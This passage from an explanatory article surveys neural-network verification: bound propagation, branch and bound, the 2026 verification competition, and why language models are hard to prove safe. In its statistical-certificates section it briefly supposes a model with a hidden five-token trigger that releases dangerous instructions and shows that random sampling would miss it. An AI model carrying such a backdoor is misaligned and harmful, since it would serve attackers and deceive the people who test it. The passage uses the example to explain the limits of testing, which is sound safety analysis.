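Splitting the input range at x = 0 also proves the property. If x ≥ 0, then h1 = x and h2 = 0, so y = x ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and h2 = −x, so y = −x ≤ 1. The network computes the absolute value of x, so its maximum output over the input range is exactly 1.

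### Linear bound propagation

The same straight-line trick works for any ReLU neuron. Suppose the value z that enters the ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z throughout the range, and if u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0. Researchers call such a neuron stable, and a verifier can treat it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and the verifier uses two lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ between 0 and 1.

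CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, starts at the output and works backwards. At each unstable neuron it substitutes the upper or the lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. When it reaches the input, it has bounded the output above and below by linear functions of the input. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to find because each input can be set to the end of its range that makes the function larger.

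Carrying the input through all the layers matters more as networks get deeper. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used interval arithmetic in place of CROWN for some of the intermediate bounds in networks with 256 neurons per layer. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.64 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer network, which made the six-layer bounds useless.

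The slope λ of the lower line can be chosen freely, but a bad choice loosens the bound. In the two-neuron network, the lower lines give y ≥ (λ₁ − λ₂)x. With equal slopes this is y ≥ 0, which is exact, but with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0 it is only y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes step by step to tighten the final bound, much as training adjusts weights. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the result stays sound even if the slopes are poorly adjusted.

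### Branch and bound

These linear bounds cannot prove some true claims, whatever slopes are used. Suppose the example has two more neurons, h3 = ReLU(2x) and h4 = ReLU(−2x), and its output is h1 + h2 − h3 − h4. The output equals |x| − 2|x| = −|x|, so it never exceeds 0. But the best upper line for h1 + h2 is still 1, and the best lower line for h3 + h4 is 0, so linear bounds can prove only that the output is at most 1, not that it is at most 0.5. Splitting at x = 0 makes all four neurons stable in each half, and each half then needs only a one-line proof.

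Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes bounds for the whole input set, and if they don't settle the claim, it splits the problem in two and repeats the computation on each part. It can split the range of an input or the sign of an unstable neuron. A network has finitely many ReLUs, and once every sign is fixed the network is linear, so splitting on signs must eventually settle the claim. In exact arithmetic the method is therefore sound and complete. But each split can double the number of cases, so 300 unstable neurons can produce up to 2^300 cases.

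Splitting on a hidden neuron is complicated because the inputs for which its z is at least 0 usually do not form a box. β-CROWN handles this with a multiplier, β ≥ 0. When z ≥ 0, y ≤ y + βz, so the verifier computes an upper bound for y + βz and adjusts β to make that bound as low as possible. This replaces a separate optimization problem for each case, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at a time.

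Memory then becomes a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. Dividing the weights and the bounds' coefficients between two processors cut peak memory on each from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. For deeper networks, their version of this method falls back on interval arithmetic in places, which caused the loss of precision described above. Dividing only the weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent.

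### Exact encodings

A network can also go straight to a general-purpose solver. For an SMT solver, h = ReLU(z) becomes

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

For a mixed-integer solver, which optimizes a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers, each unstable neuron gets a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These inequalities force h = z when δ = 1 and h = 0 when δ = 0. If δ can be fractional, they allow exactly the points on or above the ReLU's graph and on or below the slanted upper line. A mixed-integer solver usually starts with this relaxed problem and then branches on the switches, so exact encodings and bound propagation share this geometry.

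An SMT solver that treats every "or" as a choice may try every combination of active and inactive neurons. As the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, Guy Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to delay these choices as long as possible. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It keeps a value for every variable and lets some ReLU equations be temporarily false. It then repairs one violated equation at a time, which may break others, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if the repairs fail.

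*Reluplex* (2017) tested the method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, about ten times as large as the networks earlier methods could handle. Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

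### NP-completeness

*Reluplex* also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it in polynomial time. In verification, the yes-or-no problem is whether a counterexample exists. A list of which neurons are active is enough evidence for a "yes", because once those are fixed, only linear inequalities remain, and a computer can solve them in polynomial time.

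The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses such as "a or b or not c" with "and", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes them all hold. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks with this purpose. Each has one input between 0 and 1 for every variable, and a single hidden layer with one neuron for every clause and two for every variable. A construction of that size works as follows:

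- For the clause "a or b or not c", add the neuron ReLU(c − a − b). When the inputs are 0 or 1, its value is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
- For the variable a, add ReLU(a) and ReLU(2a − 1). Their difference is 0 when a is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these differences, so it is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1.

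The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, even though the network has only one hidden layer.

A complete verifier for ReLU networks can therefore run in polynomial time on all inputs only if P = NP, which remains an open question. Many researchers used to make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of the number of variables n. It thus no longer follows from a standard assumption that complete verifiers take exponential time.

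The refutation does not make today's verifiers any faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Practical progress has come from tighter bounds and faster hardware. This progress is possible on particular networks because NP-completeness concerns only the worst case.

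### The 2026 verification competition

The best measure of that progress is VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organizers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores 0. The organizers group related instances into benchmarks and scale the totals on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

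The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Many of the properties are local robustness for images. Others require, for example, that database networks give a larger estimate for a larger input, or that networks that predict power flows keep within the limits of generators and transmission lines. Some benchmarks concern networks that control physical systems, and one uses small vision transformers.

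The only language benchmark, safeNLP, shows why the choice of input set matters. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the benchmark covers only a small classifier that takes 30 such numbers as input. Each input set is the smallest box containing the lists for a group of automatically generated rewordings. Of 1,080 such boxes, the leading tools proved 418 safe and found counterexamples in 662. However, a point in a box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that the generator missed may lie outside the box.

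Thirteen tools took part. The table gives the main-track results that Ladner and colleagues report for the top four and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of instances solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
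| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

α,β-CROWN combines the α and β methods described above. It also won from 2021 to 2024, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, and again in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked only seven tools. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample by following the network's gradients and then tries bound propagation without any splitting. That it solved nearly half the instances suggests that many of them are no longer hard. At the other extreme, no tool proved a single property of the traffic-sign networks, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances.

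An AI coding agent wrote most of the runner-up, vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mainly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak also co-wrote the competition report. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques in use, including bound propagation, mixed-integer solving and its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. It finished ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years. It also had no penalties, which is good evidence that its answers are reliable, but that evidence comes from testing, and nobody has proved that its code is sound.

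### Wrong answers

A penalty of 150 points cancels fifteen correct answers, so errors can decide the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 89 per cent of the safeNLP benchmark but scored nothing on it because of 86 penalties, and without its penalties it would have overtaken PyRAT. Agate, an unfinished tool, received the most penalties, 955, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The published count combines false proofs with bad or missing counterexamples, although only false proofs make a verifier unsound.

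False proofs are also hard to detect. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must provide a counterexample. If no tool finds one, every claim of a proof earns points. On the vision-transformer benchmark, for example, ACT earned full marks for 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN produced 123, and we cannot tell from the scores whether ACT was stronger or unsound.

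Two benchmarks address this problem. The 3-SAT networks come from formulas whose answers the organizers know, and four tools solved all 100. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to be hard for the usual search methods to find. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 instances and vibecheck solved 53, but α,β-CROWN finished behind vibecheck because it received its only penalty on this benchmark.

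### Why a very large network can be easy to verify

The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters. Its 18 instances allowed changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 and vibecheck proved 16.

This is possible because the weights are known constants and only the inputs are unknown. In a larger network, each pass of bound propagation takes moderately more computation, but graphics processors handle this arithmetic well. The exponential growth comes from the unstable neurons. If only one pixel changes, or all pixels change by a tiny amount, most neurons stay on the same side of zero, so the network is close to linear on those inputs and few neurons need splitting. One benchmark includes small networks rewritten into equivalent ones with more unstable neurons, which makes the same properties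 harder to prove.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition's CIFAR-100 networks have fewer than 4 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 80 per cent of their instances, partly because the proposers had removed the easiest ones. The VGGNet16 proofs cover only 18 small sets of pictures, so they do not verify the network for images in general.

For larger input sets, researchers can train a network so that it is easier to verify, typically by adding a penalty for loose interval bounds. They then measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. One competition benchmark includes six such networks, and Ladner and colleagues report the following for three of them:

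| Images and ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds per image. The wider network is more accurate, but the verifier proved robustness for fewer images and timed out more than twice as often, so some of the missing proofs may reflect the verifier's limits rather than the network's. Requiring robustness to larger changes reduces accuracy much more. At 8/255, even accuracy on unmodified images falls to 57 per cent, on a task with only ten classes.

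### Real and floating-point arithmetic

The formulas above use real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs. A theorem about the real-valued network may therefore be false of the program that runs, just as the proof about the summing loop failed for 32-bit integers.

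Rounding also affects the verifier. If it computes its bounds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, an upper bound can come out slightly too low, and the verifier can accept a false claim. To prevent this, a verifier can round upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT's developers say that it remains sound under floating-point rounding, but they guarantee this only on conventional processors.

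The competition had to change its rules on counterexamples for the same reason. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that broke the stated constraints by a small margin. Ladner and colleagues write that this tolerance changes the verification problem itself. For example, the two-neuron network satisfies y ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1]. The input x = 1.00005 lies just outside that range and gives y = 1.00005, which exceeds the limit on y. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the judges could have accepted this input as a counterexample, even though another tool had correctly proved the property.

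From 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the violation holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full marks, but tools that reported a proof lose no points. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so for inputs very close to the boundary, the verdict depends partly on its rounding.

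Another approach is to verify the code that implements the network, including its rounding, as one would any other program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test cases for this, from single activation functions to whole networks. Each has a known answer and is a self-contained C file, so general software verifiers can analyze it. A proof about the code covers the arithmetic the C program performs, but it still relies on a model of the compiler and processor.

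### Checking a verifier's proofs

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. When a verifier reports that a property holds, it normally provides no proof that others can check, so the trusted base includes the whole verifier, its numerical libraries and the software for its graphics processor. This gives much weaker assurance than a Lean proof, which a small kernel can recheck.

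A verifier could output a certificate instead, an object that is hard to find but easy to check. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction. Those multipliers serve as the certificate. In the two-neuron network, y = x when x ≥ 0. A counterexample in this case would need y ≥ 1.5, but x ≤ 1, and adding these inequalities gives 1.5 ≤ 1. The case x ≤ 0 works in the same way. A certificate for a whole network is a tree of such cases with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. A checker only needs to confirm that the splits cover every case and that each sum is contradictory.

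Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker of this kind for proofs from Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The competition does not yet require certificates, but its organizers name them as a long-term goal. Certificates are difficult in practice because branch and bound can produce very many cases, and the certificate has to cover all of them.

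## Why large language models resist proof

Verifiers have proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters, so a large number of weights does not by itself rule out proof. Language models are harder to verify because nobody can write a formula for most of what people want from them, their possible inputs are too many and too scattered to cover, and their internal arithmetic multiplies uncertain numbers together.

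### The missing specification

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, start from the three things a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. They derive five challenges for AI, with self-driving cars as their main example:

- Environment. Nobody can list every variable that matters in rush-hour traffic. A model that lets other drivers do anything at all would be safe to reason from, but it would produce so many spurious errors that verification becomes useless.
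- Specification. No formula defines what a camera module should recognize as a person.
- Learning. A system that keeps learning changes with new data, so a proof about today's version may not hold for tomorrow's.
- Algorithms. Verifiers have to scale to far more complex systems, and they have to answer questions about probabilities as well as yes-or-no questions.
- Design. Engineers would rather build a system correctly from the start than verify a finished one, but they lack a theory for combining learned and conventional parts.

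Some of this has become easier. Seshia and colleagues thought that a network with thousands of parameters was hard to model even when it was no longer being trained, and current tools handle far larger ones. Writing a specification has not become easier, and it is harder for language than for driving. Seshia and colleagues described specifying an AI component as "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and a chatbot's task is close to that. (Seshia discusses the July 2022 *Communications of the ACM* version of the paper in the magazine's video *Toward Verified AI*.)

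A formula about a model's output can refer only to the text, but whether that text is harmful, true or helpful also depends on things outside it. A list of household cleaners that give off poisonous gas when mixed is a useful warning to most readers, but a few could use it to make the gas. Whether "the bridge is open today" is true depends on the state of the bridge that day. Whether an answer is helpful depends on what the person asking wanted, which the prompt may not state.

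A developer could replace the missing formula with a second network that scores text for harm, and try to prove that every answer scores below some limit. That statement is precise, but proving it would not show that the scores track harm, so the problem of defining harm formally would remain.

People can write formal specifications for narrower properties, such as that the output is valid code in some format, or that it never contains a given password. Ordinary software can check these on each output, so a proof about the weights would add little. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system rather than the learned component. For example, a specification can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, without mentioning how the camera module recognizes a pedestrian. The equivalent for a language model is to write formal rules for the system around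 it.

### The number of prompts

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of 20 tokens. For prompts of 1,000 tokens the number is 10^5000.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound for sound verifiers that treat the model as a black box, meaning that they can only submit prompts and read the answers. In the worst case, the number of queries such a verifier needs grows in proportion to the number of possible prompts. If a verifier declares a model safe without trying some prompt w, it would also declare safe a second model that violates the property on w but answers every other prompt identically, because it would see the same answers from both. Such a verifier is therefore not sound.

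The bound does not apply to a verifier that can read the weights, and a huge number of inputs does not by itself stop such a verifier. A local robustness theorem can cover 10^2147 images because they fill a tiny box in which the network is nearly linear. Prompts are more spread out, because a language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and swapping one token for another replaces the whole list. A box wide enough to contain the embeddings of all 100,000 tokens would also contain a vast number of points that correspond to no text, and bound propagation over it would be too loose to prove anything useful.

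Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verification is practical only for sets of prompts that can be described compactly, such as a fixed instruction followed by a date. This rules out the theorem most people would want, one that covers anything a user might type.

### Bounds through attention

Language models are transformers, a type of network whose characteristic step is called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of d numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query q with the key k_j of each token it can see, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

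s_j = q · k_j / √d

w_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

The result is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by the w_j.

In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies its uncertain inputs by known constants. In attention, the queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so the network multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. Suppose a query and a key each consist of the single number x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. A linear lower bound on the product of two numbers in that range does no better. The product equals −1 when one number is 1 and the other is −1, so any flat surface that doesn't rise above it at either of those two points must be at −1 or lower midway between them, where the true value is 0.

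The exponentials then magnify the uncertainty. Suppose a query and two keys have 64 entries each, all nominally 1, and a verifier has bounded each entry to within 0.1. Each product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, so each score lies between 6.48 and 9.68. If the verifier lets the two scores vary independently, the weight on the first token can be anything from 4 to 96 per cent. Some of that spread is real, because the weight still ranges from 15 to 85 per cent when both scores use the same query. But with bounds this wide, the verifier can establish almost nothing about which token the network attends to, and it has to carry that uncertainty into the next layer.

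Loose bounds get worse with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that bounds computed with interval arithmetic grow as ρ^k over k layers, where ρ depends on the sizes of the weights. At ρ = 2, twenty layers could widen a range about a millionfold. They measured this on ReLU networks, which have no attention, so their results show the effect of depth alone.

The vision-transformer benchmark in the 2026 verification competition gives an idea of what current tools can do. According to Ladner and colleagues, its two networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, and three attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. One network divides a CIFAR-10 photograph into 4 squares and the other into 16, and both treat each square as a token. The benchmark also uses a simplified form of normalization. Transformers usually rescale each token's numbers by their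 own spread, which means dividing by another uncertain quantity. The benchmark networks rescale by constants fixed during training, which is a linear step.

α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 robustness properties for changes of at most 1/255 per colour value. The proposers had removed images that simple bound propagation could easily verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, so this share does not apply to unselected images. The networks classify about 61 per cent of unselected images correctly, so certified accuracy on those images cannot exceed that share. Language models now considered small have a billion parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as these networks.

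Larger transformers can be verified if very little about the input is uncertain. Another benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters, including some vision transformers. The two leading tools each solved 20 of its 21 instances, but these networks have only five inputs, each varying within a small range.

These results concern a single run of a network, but a language model runs once for each token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs. If a theorem bounds the chance of a bad token at p in every run, the chance that the answer contains a bad token is at most 500p.

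### Compact proofs from mechanistic interpretability

The bounds above depend on the network's layout but not on what the network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how trained networks compute their answers and try to recover a readable algorithm from the weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such an explanation could shorten a proof.

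"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" uses a task with a simple specification, Max-of-K, which is to return the largest of K numbers. The main experiments used four numbers from 0 to 63, which allows 64^4, or about 16.8 million, inputs. They covered 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random seed, which were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average. Each network has a single layer with only one attention head. Because the specification is simple and the number of inputs is manageable, any remaining difficulty comes from the network itself.

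"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all inputs, a more global claim than local robustness. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation, run on the weights of any network of a given design, never returns more than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation on one particular network. The length of the proof is measured as the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

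The networks turned out to use a simple method. The attention that a number receives grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by 1, so attention concentrates on the largest, and the network then copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned different amounts of this explanation into 102 proof strategies. These are five of them, with results averaged over the 151 networks:

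| Proof strategy | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 95.31% | 2^25 |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2^21 |
| Approximate one path through the network, with crude error bounds | 0.0003% | 2^21 |

The second strategy relies on a proof that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it is also right on the inputs that combine them. This makes the calculation about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the calculation by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. The "cruder way" minimizes two terms separately although they share a variable, which is the same error that occurs in interval arithmetic.

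Gross and colleagues identify "structureless" errors as the main barrier. An explanation never fits the weights exactly, and the remaining errors look like noise. Unless someone can show how these errors combine, a proof has to allow for the worst case. For example, 1,000 errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but the worst case is 10. In the Max-of-K networks, the table that determines attention is very nearly as simple as the explanation suggests. But when the researchers simplified each of the matrices that produce this table and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the table's error was orders of magnitude above the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that such noise often cancels out for no reason that can be explained briefly. If they are right, better interpretability will not fix the problem, and they suggest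 replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about the typical case.

The strategies that prove the most for their length are those whose explanation fits the network best, so proofs can also be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two analyses of one algorithmic task that both looked valid but contradicted each other, and compares ways of producing explanations against criteria from the philosophy of science. Compact proofs do well, and the paper calls the approach promising. That judgement concerns their value as a test of understanding and does not make them easier to apply to large models.

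### Extracting an automaton

Another approach is to replace the network with a model that verifiers already handle well, such as a weighted automaton. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Each transition between states has a number. The automaton multiplies the numbers along each path through its states and adds the products, and the total can represent the string's probability. Computer scientists have long-established algorithms for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

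Agarwal and colleagues convert a single attention layer in two steps. They first rewrite attention so that it processes tokens in order and remembers only two things: the total T of the exponentials e^(s_i) so far, and the weighted average f of the values so far. A new token with score s and value v changes them to

T′ = T + e^s

f′ = (T · f + e^s · v) / T′

After the last token, f is the output of attention. (The formula in the paper divides by the total again at the end. This is an error, as a one-token prompt shows, and removing that division fixes it.) The rewriting is exact, but the scores compare each token with the last one, so the procedure requires the last token before it can process the first.

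The second step is an approximation based on a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output on the two joined together. By a classical theorem, an automaton with r states can reproduce the outputs exactly if and only if the table has rank r, meaning every row is a combination of the same r rows. Agarwal and colleagues limit beginnings and endings to a maximum length, compute the best approximation of the table with a chosen rank, and construct the automaton from that approximation.

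This works for small alphabets. But with an alphabet of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of only two, the table has about 10^10 rows and as many columns, and filling it in would take about 10^20 runs of the network. The construction also leaves out the other layers of a real language model.

A theorem about the automaton holds for the network only as far as the two agree. To check this agreement, Agarwal and colleagues propose a test that samples a model's output and decides, with a chosen confidence, whether the model's distribution is within a distance ε of an automaton's. They measure distance by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all strings. If the automaton provably never produces a certain sentence, a model at distance ε may still produce it with probability up to ε/2, and that bound holds only with the confidence chosen for the test.

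### Certificates for edited prompts

For text, local robustness means that the answer stays the same under every edit of a prompt from a limited list, such as replacing words with synonyms. If each of 20 words has four synonyms, there are 5^20 versions of the sentence, or about 95 trillion. A verifier can check them together by finding the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of each word and its synonyms, then propagating bounds from these regions through the model.

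*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) builds such regions for language models with up to about two billion parameters. Interpretability researchers often train a simpler network to stand in for one part of a language model, because the stand-in's active neurons, or features, are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff prove upper bounds on how far the stand-in's output can differ from that of the part it replaces when the input changes, which is a narrower guarantee than one about the model's answer.

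They do this one layer at a time, because their verifiers cannot yet carry a set of inputs through the whole model. At each layer they build the input set directly from the activations that reworded sentences produce there. The certificate therefore covers only that set at that layer and is not guaranteed to cover every possible rewording of the original prompt.

In an early layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, researchers proved that each number the stand-in produced was within 1 of the true value. This bound is not very tight, since rewording a sentence changes the model's own numbers by similar amounts. The bound was larger in later layers, where attacks found inputs that actually produced large differences. Training the stand-in with verification in mind cut the proved bound by about 90 per cent in one layer. But of the 20 most active features for a sentence, only two or three provably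 stayed among the top 20 under every change considered.

Robustness to synonym substitution is hard to prove partly because it does not always hold. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next token in 21 per cent of cases, and no verifier can prove robustness in those cases. It is also unclear whether the prediction should stay the same, since a dictionary synonym can change the meaning of a sentence or the word that naturally follows. Small changes to a photograph rarely cause this problem.

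Certificates are easier to obtain for a small classifier that takes a language model's output as input, as in the competition's safeNLP benchmark. One of its two classifiers detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions that a chatbot could answer harmfully. Each has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The proposers suggest screening prompts with such verified classifiers, but the trusted base would still include the much larger, unverified network that turns sentences into numbers.

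Developers could also try to train a whole language model so that its output can never change faster than a set rate as its input changes. Agarwal and colleagues think this would suit language models poorly. The limit would apply to distances between embeddings, which poorly reflect differences between texts, and the bounds would compound from layer to layer. A low limit would also stop the model from switching its attention sharply from one token to another, which it needs to do to follow an algorithm.

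### Statistical certificates

If proof is out of reach, a developer can draw prompts at random, run the model and count failures. Suppose that the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If the failure rate were above 0.1 per cent, a run of 3,000 trials without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. After such a run, statisticians say that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the bound is about 3/n for n trials without a failure. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million trials without a failure.

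The calculation does not depend on the number of parameters, the architecture or the number of possible prompts, so it works for any model. Some of the competition's tools use sampling for this reason. NNV and its successor n2v can use conformal prediction, which takes random inputs and computes a range that will contain the network's output with a chosen probability. Ladner and colleagues note that this method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The developer of SobolBox, a tool that searches for the extremes of a network's output by sampling, describes its "property holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

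Sampling can give a higher lower bound on average accuracy than a proof. On a Max-of-K network of average quality, 3,000 random inputs would typically support a lower bound of about 99.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, while the best of the shorter proofs in the table guarantees 95.3 per cent. The proof's bound is certain, but it allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs.

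A statistical certificate is valid only under certain conditions. Without a specification, somebody has to judge whether each answer is a failure, and if the judge misses half of the failures, the true bound is double the reported one. The developer must also not have tuned the model on the test prompts. Even with a valid certificate, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 1,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million conversations daily.

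Most importantly, the bound holds only for the distribution from which the developer drew the prompts. It no longer applies if users start asking about different things, and it gives no guarantee against an attacker, who chooses prompts because they cause failures. Suppose a model gives out dangerous instructions whenever a prompt contains one particular sequence of five tokens. If each token were drawn at random, that sequence would appear at a given position with probability 10^−25, and it might never appear in ordinary conversation. Three billion trials would very probably miss it, and the certificate would still be correct, because the failure rate on ordinary prompts is tiny. But anyone who knew the sequence could trigger the failure every time. An attempt to prove the model safe on all inputs would either rule out such a sequence or fail, leaving the question open.

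## Translating plain language into formal specifications

Ordinary software is easier to specify than a language model's answers, but writing a formal specification still takes training in logic and a lot of time. Language models can now do part of this work through autoformalization, the automatic translation of natural language into formal statements or proofs.

The term "autoformalization" dates from 2018 and comes from research on mathematics in proof assistants. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues) surveys 81 papers and finds that researchers in fields such as automated planning do the same kind of translation without using the term. It defines formalization as turning an informal expression into a valid expression of a formal reasoning language that is equivalent by some stated criterion. Autoformalization is formalization by a computer.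 The criterion is necessary because a formal language rarely captures everything in the English. No program can apply the criterion directly because English has no exact meaning to compute with, so every project checks an approximation.

Four tasks go by this name:

| What is translated | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem statement | A theorem in English and symbols | A formal statement without a proof |
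| Whole proof | A theorem and its written proof | A formal statement and a proof that the checker accepts |
| Software requirement | A sentence or document about what a program must do | A formal specification, such as a precondition and postcondition |
| Existing code | A program's source text | A formal model of the program's states and steps |

Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that a theorem prover may return any valid proof, whereas a proof translator has to follow a particular argument. Both need formal definitions of everything the theorem mentions.

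### A translation pipeline

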